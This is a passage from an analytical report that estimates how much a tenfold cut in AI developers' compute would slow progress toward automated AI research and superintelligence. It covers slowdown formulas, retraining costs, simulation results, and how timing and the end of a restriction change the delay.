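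After the cut, T is flat, so h equals the growth rate of software efficiency. Research is 2.5 times slower, which lowers that rate from 2.30 to 0.92. Suppose for now that it stays at 0.92. Then g climbs from 0.37 towards 0.92 over the next few years. In the comparison case, where T is frozen but not cut, g gradually falls from 3.69 to 2.30 because training compute has stopped growing.

| Years after the cut | Growth of E with the cut | Growth of E without it | Times slower |
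|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 3.69 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 2.39 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.31 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 2.30 | 2.8 |
| Long run | 0.92 | 2.30 | 2.5 |

Over the first year, the developer with the cut increases its effective compute by a factor of 1.6. With E = C × S and the old stock kept, the same software progress would have given a factor of 2.8, because that formula counts old training as if it had used the new algorithms.

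The AI Futures Project converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that the index is now rising by 15 points a year and that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. If 15 points a year corresponds to the running example's growth before the cut, the index's growth would drop to 1.5 points a year on the day of the cut, then recover to 2.3 after one year and 3.4 after three. This conversion is rough, because the group increasingly doubts that a single number for training compute can determine capability.

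Holding software growth at 0.92 is the same as setting β to zero, because it assumes that further improvements never get harder. With the running example's β of 1.7 and constant research effort, the recovery is much weaker. Growth in effective compute rises from 0.37 to 0.43 after about nine months, then falls to 0.32 after three years. As software improvements get harder, the software growth that g is catching up with keeps falling. Growth also falls without the cut, from 3.69 to 1.20 within a year.

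If T fell tenfold and then went back to growing fourfold a year, h would also include that growth. After the cut, h would be at least 2.30, and it would rise further as compute for experiments recovered. Growth in effective compute would be back above 1.5 after a year and above 2.1 after two. The results below instead assume that T stays flat, with and without the cut.

### The slowdown at the same capability

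The table compares growth on the same date, but calculating N requires a comparison at the same capability. Suppose two developers, one with the cut and one without, have each just reached the same level of effective compute. They reach it at different times and with different algorithms. Let q be the software efficiency of the developer with the cut, divided by that of the other developer.

Effective compute rises by T × S a year. The developer with the cut has k times less T but q times more S, so it moves k/q times more slowly from this point:

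N = k/q, and therefore q = k/N.

If a tenfold cut in training compute makes a developer's progress five times slower, its software must be twice as efficient as that of a developer without the cut when it reached the same capability. The better algorithms make up for part of the missing training.

But the developer had to discover those better algorithms with less research effort. Its software efficiency grows at the rate R × S^(−β). The cut divides R by k^α, and having q times more software makes further gains q^β times harder, so software grows k^α × q^β times more slowly than it did for the other developer at the same capability. Once the adjustment after the cut is over, growth in effective compute is proportional to growth in software, so this is also the slowdown in capability:

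N = k^α × q^β = k^α × (k/N)^β.

Multiplying both sides by N^β gives N^(1+β) = k^(α+β), so

N = k^((α+β)/(1+β)).

The slowdown is the same at every level of capability, so it also applies to the total time between any two milestones, as long as both come well after the cut.

If h were constant, g would settle at h, as it does in the table. With constant research effort and β above zero, h keeps falling, and g settles at (1 + β) × h instead. The factor (1 + β) is the same with and without the cut, so it cancels when the two cases are compared.

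In the running example, N is 10^(2.1/2.7), or 6.0. The developer whose training compute is cut has 1.7 times as much software efficiency at any given capability. That makes its research problems 2.4 times harder, and it also has 2.5 times less research effort.

| β | Slowdown N | Software efficiency relative to an uncut developer at the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
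| 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.7 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Very large | 10 | 1.0 |

The two ends of the table make sense. If β is zero, further improvements are no harder than earlier ones, so extra software can fully replace the missing training and only the loss of research effort matters. That gives k^α, the low bound from before. If β is very large, software barely improves whatever the developer does, so nearly all progress comes from training, which is ten times slower.

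The high bound, k^(α+β), is 126 in the running example, and N is 126 raised to the power 1/(1+β). N is much lower because the developer makes up for most of the tenfold shortage by training longer.

N also depends less on α than the low bound does. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the low bound by 26%, but raises N by only 9% in the running example. The table below shows N for α = 0.22 (a literal reading of the AI 2027 interviews), 0.4 (the poll of people who work on AI), and 0.65 (the value that the AI Futures Project's model approaches when AI labour is abundant).

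| Slowdown from a tenfold cut | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.22 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| α = 0.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| α = 0.65 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 7.4 |

A β of about 0.5 fits past software progress best, and it implies a slowdown closer to 4 than 6 unless AI is already doing most of the research. With α at 0.4, Kokotajlo's guess of 3 would require a β of about 0.15, which is a little below the range of published estimates.

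Since N is a power of k, the formula also covers other cuts. A rule that left a company like Anthropic with 20% of its compute for R&D, a threefold cut, would slow progress by a factor of 2.4 with β = 1.7 and 1.9 with β = 0.5. A rule that left 5%, a 12-fold cut, would slow it by factors of 6.9 and 4.4, respectively. The slowdowns from successive cuts multiply, so two tenfold cuts would slow progress by factors of 36 and 16, though α is unlikely to stay the same over such a large range.

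### Cutting training and experiments by different amounts

So far the cut has reduced training and experiments by the same factor. The derivation works just as well with two separate factors, k_T for training and k_X for experiments. The first equation becomes N = k_T/q and the second becomes N = k_X^α × q^β. Together they give

N = k_T^(β/(1+β)) × k_X^(α/(1+β)).

| Slowdown from a tenfold cut to | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.7 |
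|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Experiments alone | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Both | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

In the running example, most of the slowdown comes from the cut to training. E = C × S gave almost the reverse for the day of the cut, with progress only 1.5 times slower if research continued at full speed. With E′ = T × S, a developer with excellent algorithms but few training chips takes a long time to turn those algorithms into a better model.

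The result depends heavily on β. If β is large, software gets hard to improve, so a developer can't easily make up for lost training. Losing some research effort slows the developer little, because research was bringing only small gains. If β is 0.5, the cuts to training and research effort matter about equally.

A limit on final training runs alone would free some compute for experiments, but this would hardly reduce the slowdown. For OpenAI in 2024, moving the freed compute to experiments would have lowered the slowdown from 4.3 to 4.2 with β = 1.7.

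A developer whose total R&D compute has fallen can choose how to divide what is left between training and experiments. According to the formula, it progresses fastest when the ratio of training compute to experiment compute is β to α, whatever its budget. A developer already using this split would therefore keep it after a cut and reduce both uses by the same proportion, which supports the assumption of equal cuts.

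Actual compute use doesn't match the best split very well. The best split would put 81% of compute into training with β = 1.7 and α = 0.4, or 56% with β = 0.5. OpenAI's final training runs used about 10% of its R&D compute in 2024, according to Denain and Wu's figures. If OpenAI had kept that split until a tenfold cut and then moved to an even one, its training compute would have fallen only twofold and its experiment compute 18-fold. The formula would then give a slowdown of 2.4 instead of 6.0.

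But OpenAI could have made the same move before any cut, and by the same formula it would have progressed about 2.5 times faster. A company in a race would be unlikely to miss a gain that large. One explanation is that much of the compute outside final runs, such as compute for synthetic data and unreleased models, contributes to later models as training does in the formula. The other is that β is lower than 1.7. With β = 0.5, the move would have made progress only about 1.5 times faster.

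### Algorithms that need large runs

E′ = T × S uses the same software efficiency for any amount of training, but efficiency can vary with the amount. In Davidson's mixture-of-experts example, a tenfold cut in compute reduced the effective size of a run 13-fold. If k_T is set to 13 to match and k_X stays at 10, N rises from 6.0 to 7.1 with β = 1.7, and from 4.0 to 4.3 with β = 0.5.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a more extreme case. It argues that the usual practice of multiplying compute by algorithms is wrong because past algorithmic gains have strongly favoured large runs. In its alternative model, better algorithms raise capability proportionally, but only while the developer has enough training compute to use them. A developer that had just enough compute before a tenfold cut would gain nothing after it from further discoveries of the same kind.

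However, the same paper suggests that a lasting shortage of compute could lead developers to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. It is also unclear whether algorithms that work well only in large models need a lot of compute in each training run or only in total. If a developer keeps training an existing model, the total compute behind it doesn't shrink after a cut, so these algorithms could go on working. A developer that has to start new, smaller models would lose more of the benefit. The correction from 6.0 to 7.1 is therefore plausible for some algorithms and too large for others.

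### Why both formulas lead to the same slowdown

With constant research effort, E = C × S and E′ = T × S give the same N in the long run. Suppose that T and R stay constant for many years after the cut. Cumulative compute then grows in proportion to T × t, where t is the time since the cut, and software efficiency grows in proportion to (R × t)^(1/β). Their product is proportional to

T × R^(1/β) × t^(1+1/β).

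Adding up T × S year by year gives the same expression divided by 1 + 1/β. This lowers effective compute by the same proportion with and without the cut, so it doesn't affect N. In both formulas, the cut divides T by k and R by k^α, so the developer has to increase t by a factor of k^((α+β)/(1+β)) to compensate.

The formulas differ in how they get there. The next table shows the running example with a frozen baseline, measuring N from the day of the cut. The first and last columns use E = C × S, either keeping the old stock or dividing it by 10.

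| Increase in effective compute | C × S, stock kept | E′ = T × S | C × S, stock divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 7.6 | 16 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| 100 times | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Limit | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With E′ = T × S, the slowdown starts at a factor of 10 and falls as the developer with the cut comes to have more efficient software than a developer without the cut had at the same capability. When effective compute has risen tenfold, its software is 1.6 times as efficient as the other developer's was at that level, close to the eventual 1.7. The tenfold rise takes 7.9 years with the cut and 1.2 years without it.

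A lower β widens the gap between N in the first years and N in the long run. For β = 0.5, N is 6.9 for a doubling of effective compute, 5.1 for a tenfold increase, and 4.0 in the long run. Extra software is a better substitute for training in this case, but the developer needs time to build up its lead. Short-term and long-term estimates can therefore differ more than estimates based on two reasonable guesses at α.

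The long-run agreement depends on research effort staying constant. This assumption is natural if experiments are the only input to research, as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, because effort then stops growing when compute does. The assumption also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep speeding up their own improvement without more chips.

If AI systems do more of the research as they improve, research effort rises with capability instead of staying constant. A developer whose compute isn't cut might then get from automated coding to superintelligence in a few months. Cumulative compute hardly changes in that time, so E = C × S with the old stock kept gives a slowdown of about 2.5, however large the increase in capability. With E′ = T × S, the slowdown still approaches 6.0, because the derivation only requires research effort to be k^α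 times lower at each level of capability.

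## When models have to be retrained from scratch

The formula E′ = T × S treats a developer's training as one run that never ends, so the developer can add every new algorithm to its existing model. Many improvements can be added this way, but some require a new model. To use those, a developer has to redo the training that went into its old model, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute.

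### What an existing model can absorb

The improvements that take the least compute require no further training. A company can write better prompts, give the model tools such as a search engine, or wrap it in software that lets it work through a long task in steps. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, also includes quantization in this group, which means rounding the numbers that make up the model so that it takes less compute to run.

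Fine-tuning (brief extra training on chosen examples) and further reinforcement learning both adjust a model's existing weights. Reinforcement learning can take a great deal of compute, but the developer keeps what the model learned in pre-training.

A new architecture usually requires a new training run. A model's weights only work in the architecture they were trained in, so a developer that rearranges the layers has to retrain most of them. Better pre-training data is an intermediate case, because a developer can continue training an old model on better text, but most of that model's compute was already used on worse text. The data case matters because Patel and Han attributed more of the past gain to newer data than to newer model recipes.

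It is unclear how long a developer can keep improving an old base model, the product of pre-training. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) raises the possibility that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the base model already had, in which case the gains might soon run out. OpenAI's record suggests the gains can last quite a while. According to the Chinese-language Wallstreetcn article *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, the research firm SemiAnalysis believes the reasoning models o1 and o3 and the GPT-5 series are all built on base models from the time of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. OpenAI has never confirmed this.

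### How often developers start again

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, it was the company's first base model trained from scratch since GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it built Astra with its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas. Astra may be a second new base model within five months, but a very large run can also start from an existing model.

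Google publishes more about which model descends from which. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025), Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of any earlier model. Google then built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash on Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 3.6 Flash on Gemini 3.5 Flash. In July 2026, Google announced in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* that it had started its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4. Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the first Gemini 4 model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, ten and a half months after Gemini 3 Pro. In between, Google published 15 other Gemini model cards, going by the dates on its *Model cards* list.

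So even with plentiful compute, these two companies seem to start a new flagship base model about once a year and improve the existing one in between. Compute is part of the reason, but a new base model also has to beat one that the developer has tuned for months, and methods that worked on the old model may not work on the new one.

### Retraining when AI does the research

Davidson asks how much retraining would slow progress after AI has taken over all AI research. Progress might then speed up, because better software makes AIs better at research, so they improve the software faster. In Davidson's median case, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, but the range runs from two doublings to more than ten.

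Retraining adds a second step to each round of improvement. For the whole cycle to take half as long, developers have to find improvements twice as fast and also train each model in half the time. They can halve the training time with one more doubling of training efficiency, by training an equally smart model on half the compute. Normally they would use that doubling to train a smarter model on the same compute. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling were enough to double the pace without retraining, retraining would raise the number to two, and acceleration would take twice as long.

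This argument assumes that research and training alternate, although in practice they overlap. It also assumes that developers can keep shortening training runs by spreading them across more chips.

Davidson also built two spreadsheet models. Both begin with an AI system that can do all AI research, which a developer has just trained with 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days. Algorithmic efficiency is then doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the first spreadsheet, all the compute goes into research, and each new algorithm immediately makes the AI system more productive. In the second, half the compute goes into research and half into continuous retraining, so a better algorithm makes only later training more effective. Effective compute in the second spreadsheet is 1.6 times its starting level after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200 days.

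Both models run until software efficiency becomes infinite. Real software would reach some limit before then, and infinite efficiency represents that limit in the models. The table shows how long each model takes to get there.

| Software doublings that double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
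| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the process about 3 times longer if the first run takes 100 days, and about 2 times longer if it takes 30 days. Both effects are far larger than the 20% from the argument about doublings, because the spreadsheets start with longer training runs. In the spreadsheets, the latest run still took 100 or 30 days even though software progress has already become ten times faster. The argument about doublings assumes that developers shortened their runs as progress sped up, so training would take little time by this stage. Davidson therefore considers the spreadsheets more apt if automation arrives suddenly, and the smaller effect more apt if it arrives gradually.

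These figures describe very fast automated research with the same total compute in every case, so they don't estimate the slowdown from a compute cut. The second spreadsheet adds new training to the old total at the efficiency reached by that time, as E′ = T × S does, so models don't start from zero, despite the note's title. The first spreadsheet applies every new algorithm to the whole stock of past training. The factors of 2 and 3 therefore mostly measure the difference between these two ways of counting. Ege Erdil made a separate version in which each new model does start from scratch.

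Using efficiency gains to shorten training does, however, also apply to a cut. After a tenfold cut, a developer would need 3.3 doublings of software efficiency to train an equally good model from scratch in the usual time, and none of those doublings would make the model more capable. They would take two and a half years if software kept improving at the running example's rate just after the cut.

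### The longest run worth doing

A developer can also make up for missing chips by training for longer. With a tenth of the chips, a run ten times as long uses the same number of FLOP. But to finish by the same date, the longer run has to start much earlier, with older algorithms.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where to stop. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts later, it can use better chips and algorithms, but it has less time to train. Call the length of the run L, in years, and suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a yearly rate g. If the developer waits another hundredth of a year, each remaining day of training becomes g per cent more valuable, but the run becomes 1/L per cent shorter. The gain and the loss are equal when

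L = 1/g.

Any run longer than this loses to one that started later. The answer depends on what improves while the developer waits.

| What improves during the wait | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budgets, with no new chips during the run | 9.1 months |
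| Chips, algorithms and budgets, with no new chips during the run | 6.5 months |

A growing budget gives a developer a reason to wait only if it cannot add chips during a training run. If it can, it may as well start now and install new chips as they arrive. The prospect of better algorithms can still be a reason to wait, because the developer largely settles its training method at the start. In an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas made the related point that a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a large run. After a cut in compute, the company could run fewer experiments to check them, and a failed run would set it back longer.

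The 2022 figures are based on slow algorithmic progress, a 44-fold gain over seven years in computer vision. Epoch AI later updated the second scenario in the table, assuming that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35. This shortens the longest worthwhile training run from 1.2 years to 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

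Under a fixed limit on FLOP, better chips and bigger budgets no longer help, so only better algorithms give the developer a reason to wait. In the running example without the cut, software efficiency grows about 10-fold a year (a continuous rate of 2.30), and the best run lasts 5.2 months. Just after the cut, research is 2.5 times slower, and the best run lasts 13 months. If algorithms improved only 3-fold a year before the cut, the best run would lengthen from 11 months to 27.

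The next table compares three runs that finish on the same date after a tenfold cut, assuming that software keeps improving at the same rate as just after the cut. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Length of the run | FLOP, relative to a 5.2-month run without the cut | Efficiency of its algorithms, relative to the newest at the finish | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 months | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
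| 13 months | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.092 |
| 52 months | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.019 |

A run ten times as long recovers all the missing FLOP, but its algorithms are more than four years old when it ends, and it is the worst of the three options. The best is to train 2.5 times as long as before, using a quarter of the original FLOP.

A developer could also take compute from other work to protect a new training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. If each company lost 90% of its R&D compute budget and spent the remaining 10% on final runs, OpenAI could pay for about as many runs as before, Z.ai for about 80% as many and MiniMax for less than half as many. None would have compute left for experiments or improving its current models.

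### Starting again after a cut

In the running example, a developer whose compute wasn't cut could start from zero and match its old model in a little over three months. At a tenth of the speed, retraining would take 2.7 years, or 2.4 years if the developer first waited six months for better algorithms. In those 2.4 years, it could instead have increased the effective compute of its existing model 2.6-fold.

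A developer retraining from scratch could still reuse earlier work. The old model can generate training text for the new one, and companies keep much of what they made for reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis reports that developers reuse the practice environments they buy, such as imitation websites at about $20,000 each, and use records of earlier runs in later training. If this reuse halved the compute needed, the developer could match its old model in 1.3 years instead of 2.4.

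Restarts may also raise the slowdown factor, depending on how long a training run can last. The next table shows how long a developer takes to reach ten times the effective compute it had on the day of the cut, with compute flat in both cases. The developer either keeps training its existing model or trains one new model from scratch, using the algorithms available when that run starts. If it trains a new model, it chooses the start date that lets it finish soonest.

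| Route to a tenfold increase | β | Without the cut | With the cut | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training the existing model | 0.5 | 1.0 years | 4.9 years | 5.1 |
| New model, run of any length | 0.5 | 1.5 years | 7.4 years | 4.8 |
| New model, run of at most one year | 0.5 | 1.5 years | 10.2 years | 6.7 |
| Keep training the existing model | 1.7 | 1.2 years | 7.9 years | 6.5 |
| New model, run of any length | 1.7 | 1.9 years | 12.5 years | 6.5 |
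| New model, run of at most one year | 1.7 | 2.1 years | 176 years | 82 |

If developers can make training runs as long as they like, a restart lengthens both timelines by a similar proportion, so N hardly changes. The delay still grows, from 6.7 to 10.5 years with β = 1.7 and from 4.0 to 5.8 years with β = 0.5.

But the runs behind those results are implausibly long. With the cut, the new model would train for 3.2 years if β is 0.5 and for more than 8 years if β is 1.7. Hardware fails, plans change, and few companies would commit most of their chips to one set of algorithms for that long. If runs are limited to one year, the developer has to make up for the missing FLOP with better software, as in the calculation that divides the old stock by ten. The limit raises N from 5.1 to 6.7 if β is 0.5. If β is 1.7, a restart is hopeless, so the developer would keep its old model and go without any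 improvement that needs a new one.

In the model with a median of about 6, developers never retrain from scratch. A developer with a tenth of the compute would actually have to choose between a very long retraining run and continuing to use an ageing base model, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger than the model's estimate. The difference should be small over the first year or so, since leading developers already go about that long between new base models. It would grow if the cut lasted long enough for developers to make many important discoveries that the old base model could not use.

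## Simulated results and the effect of timing

The formula for N holds α fixed, although a shortage of compute should slow research more as AI takes over the work from people. A simulation can let α change over time. The median slowdown of about 6 comes from simulations with the AI Futures Model, in which research speeds up as AI gets better at doing research.

### How the model works

The model starts from forecasts of how fast the leading developer's compute and staff will grow. It combines these with AI's contribution to calculate research effort. More research effort raises effective compute, which in turn makes AI better at research.

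The AI Futures Project divides this process into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. The second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which chooses and interprets experiments as well as the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

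Data constrain only some of the model's parameters, and the rest are guesses. Kokotajlo has written that he trusts the model's predictions of takeoff speed less than its predictions of when the Automated Coder will arrive, and most of the results for N concern takeoff.

Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published a revised version in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on 16 August 2026. It forecasts the Automated Coder mainly from coding uplift instead of task lengths. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the uplift's excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation would come at an uplift of about 20. At that rate, the excess would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19.

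The revised model can now also simulate a cut properly, because it counts each year's training based on that year's algorithms.

### Results for a tenfold cut

Each simulation starts by drawing a value for every uncertain parameter from the group's probability distributions. The model then runs twice from the same milestone. In one run, compute and staff stop growing at that point. In the other, compute also falls tenfold and stays there. The slowdown factor is the time the second run takes to reach a later milestone, divided by the time the first takes.

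The median slowdown, N, is about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. N depends little on how capable AI is when the cut comes. With every parameter at its median, it ranges from 5.2 to about 6 across capability levels. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median is about 5, because human researchers still do much of the work at that stage and keep working after the cut.

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how fast software efficiency is improving now, and the other main source is α. The formula for N shows roughly how the two interact. If research effort has been growing 3.5-fold a year, the figure used earlier to estimate β, then a faster measured rate of software progress implies a lower β and so a smaller slowdown. In the table, an α of 0.4 represents research today and 0.65 represents research with abundant AI labour.

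| Software growth per year | Implied β | N with α = 0.4 | N with α = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 3 times | 1.1 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| 10 times | 0.54 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 50 times | 0.32 | 3.5 | 5.4 |

These values range from 3.5 to 7.5, close to the simulated interval. With a β of about 0.5, the slowdown is close to 6 only if AI does most of the research.

The table uses the same growth law as the simulations and the group's own values of α, so its agreement with the simulated results is not independent confirmation. The agreement does suggest that the simulated interval of 3.5 to 8 mostly reflects uncertainty about two numbers. That interval is probably too narrow, because it leaves out the chance that the growth law is wrong or that developers have to retrain their models from scratch.

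The faster progress of 2026 doesn't show which row is right. Software efficiency may now be growing by much more than a factor of 10 a year, but AI has also increased research effort. If both rose together, β could be the same as before.

### When compute stops growing but does not fall

Both runs in the tenfold-cut simulation have flat compute, so N leaves out the effect of ending growth. An earlier exercise with the original model isolated that effect. Training and experiment compute grew until a chosen date and then stayed level. The exercise used Kokotajlo's parameter values at the time, which put the Automated Coder in 2030.

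| | No restriction | Growth stops at the start of 2027 | Growth stops at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Time from there to superintelligence | 1.33 years | More than 5 years | 4 years |
| Superintelligence | 2031 | 2044 or later | Early 2035 |

Stopping compute growth in 2027 makes the wait for the Automated Coder about 4 times as long, 12 years instead of 3. Stopping it in 2029 less than doubles the wait, from about 1.2 years to 2.2. But the later stop triples the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, because the developer has missed more than two years of compute growth by the time the Automated Coder arrives. The true factor is probably a little higher than 3, since the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing better chips.

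Waiting two years to act therefore reduces the delay to superintelligence from at least 12 years to less than 4.

A growth stop works slowly because the developer keeps the chips it has and loses only those it would have added later. The exercise assumed that experiment compute was growing about 3-fold a year and would slow to 2-fold by 2030. At those rates, a stop takes 2.1 to 3.3 years to leave the developer with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had, while a tenfold cut does so immediately.

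Research effort also keeps growing after a stop, because the developer can still hire. At the assumed growth rates, added compute multiplies research effort by about 1.3 to 1.55 a year, and added staff multiplies it by 1.1 to 1.2. Compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so a stop leaves about 30%. Software progress starts at its old pace and gradually drops towards 30% of what it would have been, averaging about half over the 12 years after a 2027 stop. Losing the growth in training compute roughly doubles the slowdown again, which gives the factor of 4.

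This calculation leaves out automation. AI labour can make up for some of the missing compute, but it achieves less when experiments are scarce. In the model, better coding alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold.

If a government cut compute tenfold when it would otherwise have kept growing, progress would slow both because growth stopped and because the level of compute fell. If flat compute stretches the last step to superintelligence from 1.33 years to 4, and the cut makes that step 6 times longer again, the step takes 24 years, or 18 times as long as with no restriction. This estimate is rough because the two exercises used different versions of the model, and in the flat-compute exercise, growth stopped two years before the Automated Coder.

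### Shorter forecasts and smaller delays

The group has moved its forecasts much earlier since the growth-stop exercise. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI's contribution had raised the rate of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive distribution had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%.

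All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The same model produced the estimate of N, so its failure to predict the speed-up is a reason to trust that estimate less, though it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low. If software is easier to improve than the group thought, β is lower and a cut slows progress less. If AI already does more of the research than the group thought, progress depends more on compute and a cut slows it more. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations and reached no strong conclusion.

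Timing has a clearer effect on the delay, because the delay is proportional to the time the same progress would take at full speed. Suppose a tenfold cut begins in January 2027 and top-expert AI would otherwise arrive in July 2027, the group's median. With a slowdown of 6, that half year becomes three years, so the delay is two and a half years. Across the simulated interval for N, the delay ranges from 15 months to three and a half years.

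A model by the blogger ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, follows the group's November model but separates two research skills, predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large run and judging whether a measured gain reflects real usefulness. Developers can easily train AI on the first, but the second requires feedback from the world, so in this model AI improves at it only a sixth as fast. As a result, top-expert AI arrives in February 2029 instead of mid-2027. With 2.1 years to go at full speed, a sixfold slowdown causes a delay of more than ten years.

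The choice between these two dates changes the delay by a factor of 4, while moving across the simulated interval for N changes it by a factor of less than 3. A government that wants to know how many years a cut would gain therefore currently needs a better forecast of AI progress more than a better estimate of the slowdown factor.

Stopping compute growth also has less effect, relative to a cut, when the forecast is shorter. If compute would have grown 2.8-fold a year, a developer whose growth stops has only 1.7 times less compute after six months than it would have had. The two baselines then give similar results because compute has little time to grow.

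Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer a separate estimate for a milder rule, under which companies would publish audited figures on their compute use and limit the share that goes to improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, so the cut factor is about 4.3. The formula gives a slowdown of 3.1 with the running example's values and 2.4 with β = 0.5. At these slowdowns, a one-year delay would mean that the same progress takes about six to nine months at full speed, which fits the group's November forecasts.

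### Cutting early or late

An early cut causes a longer total delay because more of the progress is still to come. One exercise, based on the group's treatment of software efficiency, removed 90% of the leading laboratory's present and future compute and also damaged the chip supply chain. This delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years if it happened early, but by only six months if it happened shortly before training would have finished.

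But total time may be the wrong thing to maximise. The AI Futures Project notes that most of the extra time from a fixed limit on the share of compute for research comes at fairly low capability levels. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. Compared with starting late, starting early lengthens the wait for the Automated Coder but somewhat shortens the takeoff after it. The group also gives two reasons to start early. A government that plans to wait may change its mind, or it may recognise the Automated Coder only after more dangerous systems exist.

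The rule that would let only models at least nine months old assist in AI research has little effect while AI contributes little to that research, but a large effect later, once each new model would greatly speed up work on the next. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Romeo Dean, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), judge a compute cap to be about as good as such a lag, or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag slows it more over the long term.

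### What happens when the restriction ends

All the delays so far are for a cut that lasts until the developer reaches the second milestone. If the cut ends sooner, the developer may recover some of the lost time. How much depends on how many chips it can use afterwards.

Suppose a tenfold cut lasts two years in the running example. In the first case, compute would have stayed constant without the cut, and it returns to its old level afterwards. In the second, the world keeps building data centres during the cut, and the developer's compute then jumps to where fourfold yearly growth would have taken it, which is 16 times the level before the cut and 160 times the level during it. The table shows how far the developer lags behind one that never had a cut.

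| Compute after the cut | Lag when the cut ends | One year later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to its old level | 21 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| Back to the growing trend | 21 months | 4 months | Almost none |

In the first case, the developer never recovers its lost research. Two years at 40% of normal speed produce a little under ten months of software progress, which leaves it 14 months behind. But the missing training soon hardly matters, because the developer does so much new training with better algorithms.

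In the second case, the developer makes almost two and a half years of normal progress in the first year after the cut. Research done with 16 times the old compute quickly outweighs everything the developer missed.

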